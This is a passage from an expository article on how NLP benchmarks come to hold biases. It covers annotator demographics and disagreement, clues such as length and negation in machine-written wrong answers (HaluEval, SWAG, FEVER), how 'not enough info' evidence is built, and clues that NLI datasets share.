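The gender and education differences in offensiveness and the age difference in reading could be due to chance. Pei and Jurgens compared each racial group with Asian participants, so the figures comparing Black and White participants come from subtracting one result from the other.

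Most of these differences are small, no more than a third of a point on a five-point scale. Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than White participants did, but rated the same emails as more polite, so one can't describe a group simply as stricter or more lenient.

### Whose judgements does a dataset match?

The Reddit comments came from a dataset called Ruddit, which already had offensiveness scores. White participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens concluded that Ruddit's original annotators were probably mostly White.

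However, the gap could have arisen even if all the groups had the same views. An average of several people's ratings contains less noise than one person's rating, so it correlates better with other scores. If ρ is the level of agreement between individuals, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

R = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and noise reduces a correlation in proportion to √R. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, most of them presumably from White participants. Suppose that six came from White participants and one from a Black participant. Agreement was 0.29, which makes R about 0.71 for the White average and 0.29 for the single Black rating. With identical views, the expected correlation for Black participants would be

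0.66 × √(0.29 / 0.71) = 0.42

which is about what Pei and Jurgens measured. The average difference of 0.29 points in the table is better evidence that the groups differ, because having fewer raters doesn't push an average up or down.

The same problem affects a larger international comparison, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 16,299 annotations from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers judged 300 situations from Social Chemistry, a dataset about which actions are socially acceptable, and 300 statements from DynaHate, a hate-speech dataset. Santy and colleagues then calculated how well each group's average judgements matched the original labels.

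| Group | Judgements on Social Chemistry | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Correlation with DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Other native language | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Asian | 1,160 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Latino | 314 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

They concluded that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. But White participants made almost seven times as many judgements on Social Chemistry as Black participants did. Even if every group had the same views, the formula above would predict correlations with Social Chemistry of about 0.69 for Asian participants and a little over 0.6 for Black and Latino participants, close to the measured values. The racial gaps on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of different views.

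The formula doesn't fully explain the language gap. For people whose native language isn't English, it predicts correlations of about 0.70 on Social Chemistry and 0.55 on DynaHate, but both measured correlations are clearly lower. Some of these people may have different norms, and others may have missed a connotation in English.

Santy and colleagues also found that the datasets tend to match the people who originally labelled them. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White American women with a college education, and the dataset matched White, college-educated and English-speaking volunteers well. The pattern is less clear for age, since the original annotators were mostly in their thirties but the labels matched volunteers in their twenties better (0.74, compared with 0.66 for those in their thirties).

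Background also affects which questions a benchmark includes. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. Models also ranked differently when they were scored only on the culturally sensitive questions than when they were scored on all of them. Even when the official answers are correct, the benchmark is biased in which knowledge counts as general, and translating the questions doesn't remove that bias.

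### Why a group difference says little about a person

Some studies find that annotators' gender has almost no effect on their labels. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) compared men's and women's annotations on several benchmarks, some subjective and some supposedly objective. It found no significant differences by gender, according to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025). The gender differences in POPQUORN are also either insignificant or very small.

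Mohammadi and colleagues studied English and Spanish tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by six people. A simple statistical model suggested that women were slightly more likely than men to label a tweet sexist. This difference was no longer significant once the model accounted for some tweets being more sexist and some annotators being stricter than others. Age wasn't significant either, though some differences by ethnicity, education and region were.

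Their model also shows how much people differ for reasons that demographics don't capture. It estimated a variance of 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between annotators and 0.30 between languages. Because the model is logistic, it also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29, which brings the total to 42.85. Tweets account for 79% of this total, and differences between annotators that remain after adjusting for demographics account for 13%. The paper attributes about 8% to demographics, but this appears to be a mistake, because the residual alone accounts for that 8% (3.29/42.85 = 7.7%).

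Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographics help predict how an individual annotator will label a text. They started with models that learn to predict each annotator's labels of toxic content, and added components shared by everyone in the same demographic group. The added components didn't significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

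This is compatible with real differences between groups. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, the gap between Black and White participants' offensiveness ratings of prejudiced posts was 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the chance that a randomly chosen Black participant gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen White one is

Φ(0.30/√2) = 58%

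where Φ is the same function as in the Story Cloze calculation. Guessing would give 50%, so race is a poor guide to one person's rating. But a dataset averages over many people, and individual differences largely cancel out in an average while a difference between groups does not. The make-up of the pool can therefore shift a dataset's labels even if nobody could predict an individual's answers from a demographic form.

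An annotator's other labels can be a better guide. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had a model learn about each annotator from that person's labels. In one comparison, its accuracy at predicting individual labels rose from 63% to 70% on an emotion dataset, but only from 75% to 77% on a hate speech dataset. The model had to have seen other work by the same people, as with the writing habits that Geva and colleagues studied.

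### What datasets disclose

Readers often cannot check who labelled a dataset. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 of the 135 hate-speech datasets (58%) gave no information about annotators' demographics. Age and gender were reported most often, for 33 datasets each, followed by language, for 32. Only 18 datasets reported education, and three reported political leanings.

So even datasets that report demographics often leave out annotators' beliefs, which may matter most. Gender had little effect in several of the studies above, but beliefs strongly affected ratings of prejudiced posts. A table showing an even split between men and women would therefore do little to help predict how annotators would judge such posts.

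### Reflecting before labelling

Recording a person's background also doesn't ensure that they draw on it while labelling. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tried to prompt people to do so. They asked 104 residents of the US and Canada to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a related dispute and talked to a chatbot about their own experience. The chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person account that they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without these steps.

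| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Spread of labels per post (entropy, at most 2.32 bits) | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.111 | 0.066 |

People who had reflected gave 25 of the 30 posts a higher average harm rating, but they agreed with each other less. Half of the participants had direct experience of the relevant issue, such as having migrated, but their harm ratings didn't differ significantly from everyone else's.

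Participants may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues consider this less likely because it should have made the answers more alike. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since participants trying to please the researchers may have drawn on their own experiences, and their answers could still differ. The chatbot's summaries may also have influenced participants. Because the posts were written so that background would affect how people read them, the effect on ordinary posts is probably smaller.

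Context lowered the ratings in the 2019 experiment on AAE and raised them in this one, but the two experiments used very different posts. Knowing a speaker's dialect can make a word seem less hostile, while recalling one's own experience can make a polite-sounding statement about immigrants seem more hostile.

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 crowdworkers reflect during the task instead of before it. The workers rated the fairness of short texts and noted which parts of their identity felt relevant for each one. Some changed their views or became more aware of what they didn't know, but the reflection could also be emotionally demanding. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how much the labels changed.

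### Error or information?

Annotators may disagree because someone made a mistake, because the instructions were unclear or because they see the matter differently. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey, describes a distinction that Röttger and others drew in 2022. In prescriptive annotation, the makers of a dataset want everyone to apply one definition, such as a website's rules on abuse. In descriptive annotation, they want to record the range of people's views.

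If a website bans threats, an annotator who lets a clear threat through has made an error, so it makes sense to correct the label and keep a single gold label for each item. But if the question is whether people find a joke offensive, an annotator who says "no" has answered correctly, even if everyone else says "yes". Using a single gold label here would discard the information that the dataset's makers set out to collect.

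Dataset builders still need to check for carelessness, but as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to tell from a label alone whether it was a slip or a sincere judgement. One solution is to mix in control items with obvious answers and exclude people who get them wrong. CommitmentBank, an NLI dataset, used this method, and a significant proportion of its items still received four or more different labels on a seven-point scale.

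Dissenting annotators are also sometimes right. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 SQuAD questions on which their participants' combined answer didn't fully match the official one, and found eight where the participants were right and the official answer was wrong. Anyone can check a SQuAD answer against the passage, but there is no such passage for an offensiveness rating, so a benchmark's makers must say which rule or group of people the label is meant to represent before they can show that the majority is right.

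Nine of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues exclude items on which annotators disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more consistent but removes many of the hardest cases, so a model can score well on the benchmark without being tested on posts that people disagree about.

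## What clues come from wrong answers, missing evidence and reused items?

Besides labels, benchmark makers need questions, wrong answers and, for some tasks, evidence that doesn't settle the question. These often come from different sources. If the right answers come from an existing dataset and a language model writes the wrong ones, any consistent difference between the two sets is a clue to which answer is right.

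Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and that some feature occurs in a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. A rule that accepts every answer with the feature and rejects the rest has an accuracy of

(a + 1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its current version, each of 790 questions comes with one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found the word "no" in 195 of the true answers (24.7%) and 49 of the false ones (6.2%). Choosing the answer that contains "no", and guessing when both or neither do, is therefore right 59% of the time without using the question.

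### Six features, fourteen benchmarks

A classifier can combine several such features. Namjoo and colleagues chose six: the number of negations, whether the text starts with one, the share of hedging words such as "may" or "usually", the number of words, their average length, and the number of different words divided by the total. They put the features on a common scale and trained a logistic classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer is right as

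1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₆z₆))

where the z's are the scaled features and the w's are weights learned from the data. On TruthfulQA it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. They then applied the same method to 13 other benchmarks, using only one part of each item, such as the answer, the claim or the hypothesis.

| Benchmark | Subject | Texts | AUC (guessing gives 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Invented answers | 20,000 | 0.973 |
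| MedHallu | Invented medical answers | 20,000 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions | 1,580 | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | NLI | 6,692 | 0.641 |
| SNLI | NLI | 6,607 | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 4,848 | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Invented statements | 1,908 | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 13,332 | 0.578 |
| ANLI | NLI | 2,132 | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 54,012 | 0.550 |
| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 2,000 | 0.542 |
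| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 3,270 | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 3,676 | 0.509 |
| RTE | NLI | 277 | 0.500 |

Accuracy would be misleading here because the benchmarks have different mixes of labels. The classifier judged 75% of OpenBookQA's answer options correctly, but three of every four options are wrong, so rejecting every option would also be 75% accurate.

A high AUC can come from the subject of the questions rather than from careless writing. On TruthfulQA, removing the two negation features lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.592. The questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often that nothing happens or that there is no such effect. "Nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Negation is natural in many of these answers, but it is a poor guide to truth in general. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers to 131 neutral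 factual questions. The classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, picked the true answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A low AUC doesn't mean that a benchmark is free of artefacts either. SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, even though hypothesis-only classifiers correctly label about twice as many of its examples as the majority baseline does. The six features don't include words such as "sleeping", which is one of SNLI's strongest clues. With only 277 texts, RTE's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.57.

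### Short truths and long inventions

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can recognise "hallucinations", statements that a language model has made up. Its question-answering part uses 10,000 questions and their right answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then chose the more convincing one.

The right answers average 2.3 words and the wrong ones 11.2. The instructions probably contributed to this gap by allowing a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT evidently often exceeded that limit, since the average difference is nearly nine words. HotpotQA's answers are also often just a name or a short phrase, while chatbots tend to write sentences. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the three features related to length and word variety, the AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.544. Removing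 the negation features made almost no difference.

On HaluEval's question-answering items, ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time and Claude 2, the best of the language models Li and colleagues tested, 69.8%. Li and colleagues thought the wrong answers were hard to spot because they closely resembled the right ones. The six-feature classifier reached 94.4% because it had trained on HaluEval's labels and could learn that long answers were wrong, while the language models had no such training. The clue therefore probably did little to raise the language models' scores, but it could greatly inflate the score of a hallucination detector trained on HaluEval.

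Length may also help detect wrong answers outside HaluEval. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two language models answer questions from three other datasets and tested methods for detecting wrong answers. Simple measures based on answer length often did as well as much more complex methods. But in that experiment the same model wrote both the right and the wrong answers, whereas much of the length difference in HaluEval is between answers from HotpotQA and answers written by ChatGPT.

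MedHallu similarly pairs a conclusion from PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, with a wrong answer written by a model. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and all six features together give 0.821, so length is only part of the problem.

Another part of HaluEval avoids the problem by using a single source. Li and colleagues collected 5,000 ChatGPT replies to ordinary requests and had three people check each one for made-up content, which turned up in 977 replies (19.5%). This part has a different weakness, because a model that always answers "nothing made up" would score 80.5%, slightly above the best score Li and colleagues report (80.4%).

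### How a copied benchmark keeps its clues

HaluBench, a later hallucination benchmark, has 14,900 test items, 10,000 of which are exact copies from HaluEval's question-answering part with the original labels. Namjoo and colleagues ran the six-feature test on the copied items and got an AUC of 0.971, almost the same as on the original.

The copied items make up 67% of HaluBench. If the classifier were as accurate on them as on HaluEval and merely guessed on the rest, its overall score would be

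0.67 × 94.4% + 0.33 × 50% ≈ 80%

So a detector could do well on both benchmarks mainly by noticing long answers. Its score on HaluBench would then add little independent evidence that it recognises false statements.

People who reuse a benchmark can also misreport how its items were made. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a platform for testing the safety of language models that includes HaluEval's question-answering, dialogue and summarisation data. It says that Li and colleagues generated several responses to each HaluEval prompt and kept those with low similarity. But they used that step only to choose the 5,000 ordinary requests. They made the wrong answers in the other parts with the two-step method described above, which produced the length clue.

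### SWAG and the limits of a style filter

SWAG is a 2018 benchmark whose makers knew that wrong answers could contain clues that they were wrong, and tried to prevent this. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the start of a video description and four possible endings. For "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She…", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings came mostly from the original descriptions, and a small language model wrote the wrong ones.

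Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used a procedure that they called adversarial filtering:

1. The language model wrote 1,023 alternative endings for each description.
2. They trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the descriptions to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones by length, common words and other aspects of style.
3. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers had easily identified with more convincing ones from the pool.
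4. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than guessing.

Crowdworkers then checked the results. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

Later that year, BERT reached 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the dataset to find out how.

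| Input given to BERT | Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Description and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT could answer most of the questions without the description, so the benchmark did not require the skill it was meant to test. BERT also needed more than 16,000 training examples to approach human accuracy. Researchers concluded in 2019 that it was mostly learning to recognise the style of machine-written text.

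However, the endings-only score may include some common sense. The 2018 team deliberately filtered only for style, and mentioned "riding a horse using a hose" as an event that is unlikely in any context. A model that rejects such an ending without reading the description is using knowledge of the world. Shuffling the words removes the grammar but keeps "horse" and "hose" together, so even the 60.4% isn't purely a measure of style.

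The clearest evidence that machine-written text was the problem comes from repeating the filtering with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with endings from SWAG's original language model, however many endings the procedure replaced, but it fell below 30% with endings from GPT, a stronger language model. The original model had not generated enough endings that BERT would misclassify as human-written.

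### Questions written with the answer in view

The source of the questions matters too. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the passage that contained the answer. Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, uses questions that people had typed into Google.

A question writer who can see the passage can easily borrow its words. If many writers do so, a model can find the answer by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. People using a search engine usually don't know how the answer will be worded, so this shortcut should work less well on their questions. The low partial-input scores on SQuAD don't rule out the shortcut, because it needs both the question and the passage.

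Measuring the effect would require running the same word-matching rule on both datasets. Comparing a model's ordinary scores on the two would not be enough, because the questions differ in other ways. For instance, Janiak and colleagues describe SQuAD's questions as longer and more complex than those in a version of Natural Questions.

### Claims that give away the verdict

In fact checking, the claim alone can contain clues to the correct label. FEVER, a benchmark from 2018, gives a model a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, and the model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient ("not enough info"). In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, about eight points below a leading system that used the evidence. Always giving the same label would score 33.3%.

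To find the giveaway phrases, they ranked each phrase w and label l by

P(w, l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

Local mutual information is pointwise mutual information multiplied by how often a phrase and label occur together, so rare phrases rank low. In FEVER, the top phrase for the "refutes" label was "did not". Refuted claims contained 83% of its occurrences in the training data and 90% in the development data. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" also ranked near the top. FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering existing ones, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that.

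A model might also identify a false claim using facts from its earlier training. Schuster and colleagues checked this with a simpler network, which scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% when it started with random ones, so most of its success came from FEVER itself. The comparison is weaker evidence about BERT, which had trained on Wikipedia and may have retained some of the facts.

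Claims alone predict the label even better when the "not enough info" examples are left out. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa distinguished supported claims from refuted ones with 79.1% accuracy without evidence and 92.2% with it. The six-feature classifier reached only 54.8% on the same two labels, another sign of how much a small set of features can miss. Collecting real claims instead of having annotators write them doesn't solve the problem. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which contain real claims, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text, though that text isn't meant to be evidence.

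Schuster and colleagues then tested whether models that had both the claim and the evidence were relying on the claim. For each of 239 original pairs, they wrote a new claim and new evidence, so that every claim was supported by one piece of evidence and refuted by the other:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
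| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

A model that ignores the evidence gives the same answer across each row, so it gets two of the four pairs right. Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that the leading system, NSMN, had answered correctly, so if it had ignored the evidence, it would have been right on just one of the three new pairs in each set, or 33%. NSMN scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims with the same two labels and 58.7% on the new pairs. BERT's score fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

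So NSMN did use the evidence, but much less reliably than we would expect from its ordinary score. Some of the loss may instead have occurred because much of the new evidence is false in the real world, and a model that learned Tim Roth's nationality in training might rely on that rather than on the text.

### How to show that evidence is missing

A "not enough info" example needs evidence that fails to settle the claim. Dataset makers can leave the evidence blank, choose an unrelated passage, or find one on the right subject that lacks the crucial fact. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested how this choice affects what a model learns.

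They made five versions of SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. The supported and refuted examples stayed comparable, and only the evidence in the "not enough info" examples changed. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, on each version and tested each trained model on all five. The table gives the F1 score for the "not enough info" label. The last column gives the share of 54 difficult, human-checked examples that the model recognised.

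| Evidence in the "not enough info" training examples | F1, same kind of evidence | F1, related passage found by word overlap | F1, passage from a cited paper | Checked examples recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or a fixed placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Unrelated passage | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 22% |
| Related passage found by word overlap | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69% |
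| Passage from a cited paper that doesn't settle the claim | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 68% |

The training data that produced the highest scores on test data of the same kind produced the worst results on the checked examples. If a benchmark used placeholders in both its training and test sets, a model could score perfectly on recognising insufficient evidence without being able to recognise it.

This failure is understandable because every real passage in the placeholder version's training data either supported or refuted its claim, so the model could not learn from them that a real passage might be insufficient. On the checked examples, it answered "supports" 87% of the time and "refutes" the other 13%.

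The model may have learned to rely on the length of the evidence. Qiu and colleagues also tested it on 114 checked examples whose evidence didn't settle the claim but came from the same document as the passage that did. It recognised the evidence as insufficient in 90% of these, but in none of the 54 difficult examples. The evidence in the set of 114 averaged only 24 tokens, compared with 217 in the pool from which the 54 came. The supporting and refuting evidence in the SciFact test averaged about 265 tokens, according to a calculation from the paper's figures. A rule that short evidence is insufficient would explain both results.

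Related passages are more useful for training but harder to label. When two annotators checked 250 of them, 10.8% actually supported or refuted the claim. Leaving the evidence field empty avoids this problem, which makes it tempting for anyone building a large dataset automatically. Training on a mix of all five kinds of evidence worked better than training on any one kind, and DeBERTa trained on the mix correctly identified 91.5% of the difficult examples.

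A more capable model can develop the same flaw. Without special training, Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model from 2024, recognised 96.3% of the difficult examples. This was partly because it overused the "not enough info" label, choosing it 45% of the time on a test where the correct share was 34%. After Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the placeholder version, it recognised only 1.1% of the difficult examples. When they fine-tuned it on related passages instead, it recognised 90% and became better at recognising refuted claims.

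## Do different benchmarks share the same biases?

Researchers often test a model on a second dataset to find out whether it has learned the task or only the biases of the dataset it trained on. This assumes that the two datasets have different biases. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, consider this likely because datasets differ in their sources and preparation. But if two datasets share a bias, testing on one can't reveal that a model learned it from the other.

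### What a drop in score measures

Suppose that a model has enough skill to answer 60% of a benchmark's questions, and that a clue gives away the answer to 30% of them. The model gets all of those right, along with 60% of the rest:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%

If a second benchmark contains the same clue equally often, the model scores 72% there too. The score hasn't dropped, yet both results overstate the model's skill by 12 points. Other second benchmarks would give different results:

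| Second benchmark | Score | Drop from 72% |
|---|---|---|
| The clue gives away 30% of answers | 72% | 0 points |
| The clue gives away 10% of answers | 64% | 8 points |
| No clue | 60% | 12 points |
| The clue points to a wrong answer in 10% of items | 54% | 18 points |
| No clue, but harder questions (skill of 50%) | 50% | 22 points |

If the clue reveals the answers to a share a of the first benchmark's items and a share b of the second's, and the model's skill s is the same on both, its score drops by (a − b)(1 − s) from the first to the second. This drop equals the amount by which the first benchmark overstates the model's skill only when the second has no clue and is equally hard.

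### Testing whether clues carry over

Researchers can measure the overlap directly by training a hypothesis-only classifier on one NLI dataset and testing it on another. If it beats guessing, the two datasets must share some clues. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this with four datasets. The table gives the AUC averaged over the labels, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

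| Tested on | Trained on SNLI | Trained on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| SICK | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| JOCI | 0.51 | 0.46 |

SNLI and MultiNLI share some of their clues, which is expected because their instructions for annotators were nearly identical. The result for SICK is more surprising, since nobody wrote its sentences to fit a label. Negation may explain it, because negation predicts contradiction in all three datasets.

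The part of JOCI used in this experiment takes its premises, which are photo captions, from SNLI, but its hypotheses were generated automatically. SNLI's clues were useless on this data, so using the same captions wasn't enough to produce the same clues. MultiNLI's clues were slightly misleading.

The same experiment shows how a shared clue can distort a comparison between two full models. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN on MultiNLI normally, and then again with less weight on examples whose label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The second version scored lower on SNLI (61.4% instead of 68.5%) but higher on JOCI (48.6% instead of 41.2%). Someone who tested only on SNLI as the second dataset would have concluded that reweighting made the model worse. Some of the loss on SNLI may be real, because reweighting uses the training data less efficiently, but that can't explain the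 gain on JOCI.

### Fourteen test sets

In their 2020 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other sets. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.6% on SNLI to an average of 62.2%. A hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 45.8%, below the majority-class baseline of 47.1%. They concluded that their tests had reduced the advantage from SNLI's artefacts.

The baseline seems to contain an error. On four of the test sets it roughly matches the share of neutral examples, though neutral isn't the most common label on any of them. On CB, a small set drawn from CommitmentBank, the baseline is 5.9% even though 48% of the pairs are contradictions. Using the most common label for each test set would give an average of about 53%.

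Scoring below this baseline also doesn't prove that the clues are absent. The baseline uses each test set's most common label, while a model trained on SNLI was trained on three equally common ones. On SICK, where 57% of pairs are neutral, the hypothesis-only model scored 34.3%. Yet SNLI's clues gave an AUC of 0.63 there in the 2019 experiment, and AUC doesn't depend on how common each label is.

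The results for individual datasets are more informative than the average:

| Test set | Written to fit a label? | Most common label | Hypothesis only | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Yes | 34% | 66.9% | 90.6% |
| MultiNLI, matched | Yes | 35% | 43.7% | 73.7% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | Yes | 35% | 44.2% | 73.9% |
| MPE | No | 42% | 35.9% | 65.8% |
| CB | No | 48% | 19.0% | 62.3% |
| RTE | No | 50% | 49.1% | 70.8% |
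| SICK | No | 57% | 34.3% | 56.4% |
| JOCI | No | 58% | 36.3% | 48.8% |
| SPR | No | 65% | 53.0% | 59.6% |
| Add-1 | No | 84% | 83.2% | 83.7% |

The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on only two of the 14 sets, both from MultiNLI. BERT also did better on these two than on any other set except Add-1, where always giving the same answer did slightly better than BERT.

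A rough calculation suggests that the shared clues may have added about five points to BERT's score on MultiNLI. Suppose that clues give away the label in a share c of the examples and that the hypothesis-only model guesses among three labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then c + (1 − c)/3, which makes c about a half on SNLI and a sixth on MultiNLI. If BERT got that sixth of MultiNLI right because of the clues, it would need to get about 69% of the rest right to reach its overall 74%. BERT can probably find clues that a simpler model misses, so the true gain could be higher, but most of its score must come from something else. Results on MPE support this. Its text also comes from photo captions, and BERT scored 65.8% there even though the hypothesis-only model did little better than chance.

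Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, found that six strong models trained on one NLI dataset did poorly on others, even when the datasets defined inference similarly. Pretraining on large amounts of text helped when the datasets were similar enough. This gain is hard to interpret because similar datasets are also the most likely to share clues.

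### Five attempts to remove the clues

The 2020 study also tested five methods meant to stop a model from learning SNLI's clues, applying each to the same simple neural network.

| Method | How it works | SNLI | Average of 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| ADV | Penalises the network if its representation of the hypothesis reveals the label | 78.4% | 50.5% |
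| Weighting | Gives less weight to examples that the hypothesis gives away | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| DRiFt | Trains the network on what a hypothesis-only model can't explain | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Learned-Mixin | Like DRiFt, but learns how far to trust the hypothesis-only model | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | Adds a penalty so that this trust can't fall to zero | 55.0% | 51.0% |

All five methods raised the average, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and Learned-Mixin gained 1.7 points elsewhere but lost 23 on SNLI. Switching to BERT with ordinary training raised the average by nearly 13 points.

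Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings using other examples from the same 14 datasets. Methods with an adjustable strength could therefore be tuned slightly to those datasets, which may account for some of the smaller gains. However, the average includes MultiNLI, where removing SNLI's clues should lower scores, so the average may understate the benefit on datasets without those clues.

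### New writers, same instructions

Proebsting and Poliak kept SNLI's captions and nearly all of its instructions but replaced the crowdworkers with language models. They checked 300 labels from each model by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

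They then trained a BERT classifier on each dataset's hypotheses alone and tested it on all four datasets. An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak's *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), lists the accuracies. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
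| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on SNLI was never given a premise, so it can't do the task. It still scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's data, which by the usual standard means it generalises extremely well.

In the other direction, the classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses fell from 96% to 65% when tested on SNLI. The likely reason is that SNLI's 2,500 writers used many different patterns, while GPT-4 repeated a few of them. For example, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than a fifth of GPT-4's contradictions. A classifier trained on SNLI would therefore recognise the patterns in GPT-4's text, but one trained on GPT-4's text would miss many of those in SNLI.

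There are at least three possible reasons why SNLI and GPT-4's data share so many clues:

- **The instructions.** Language models tend to copy features of their prompts, and several giveaway words appear in the examples that the models saw. One is "There", which signalled entailment in 86% of its uses by GPT-4 and 99% by Mistral. The same word had the highest z-score for entailment in Gardner and colleagues' analysis of SNLI. But "There is" is also a natural way to begin describing a picture.
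- **The captions.** The classifier never sees them, but they influence what people and models write. Most describe an activity, so naming a different activity is an easy way to contradict them.
- **SNLI itself.** The language models may have read the corpus during training and learned its habits.

The 2019 experiment helps separate the effect of the source text from that of the instructions. SNLI's clues did not work on JOCI, which uses SNLI's captions but not its instructions. Some of them did work on MultiNLI, which has similar instructions but different source text. That suggests the instructions matter more, although JOCI's hypotheses came from an automatic process rather than a writer who could react to the captions.

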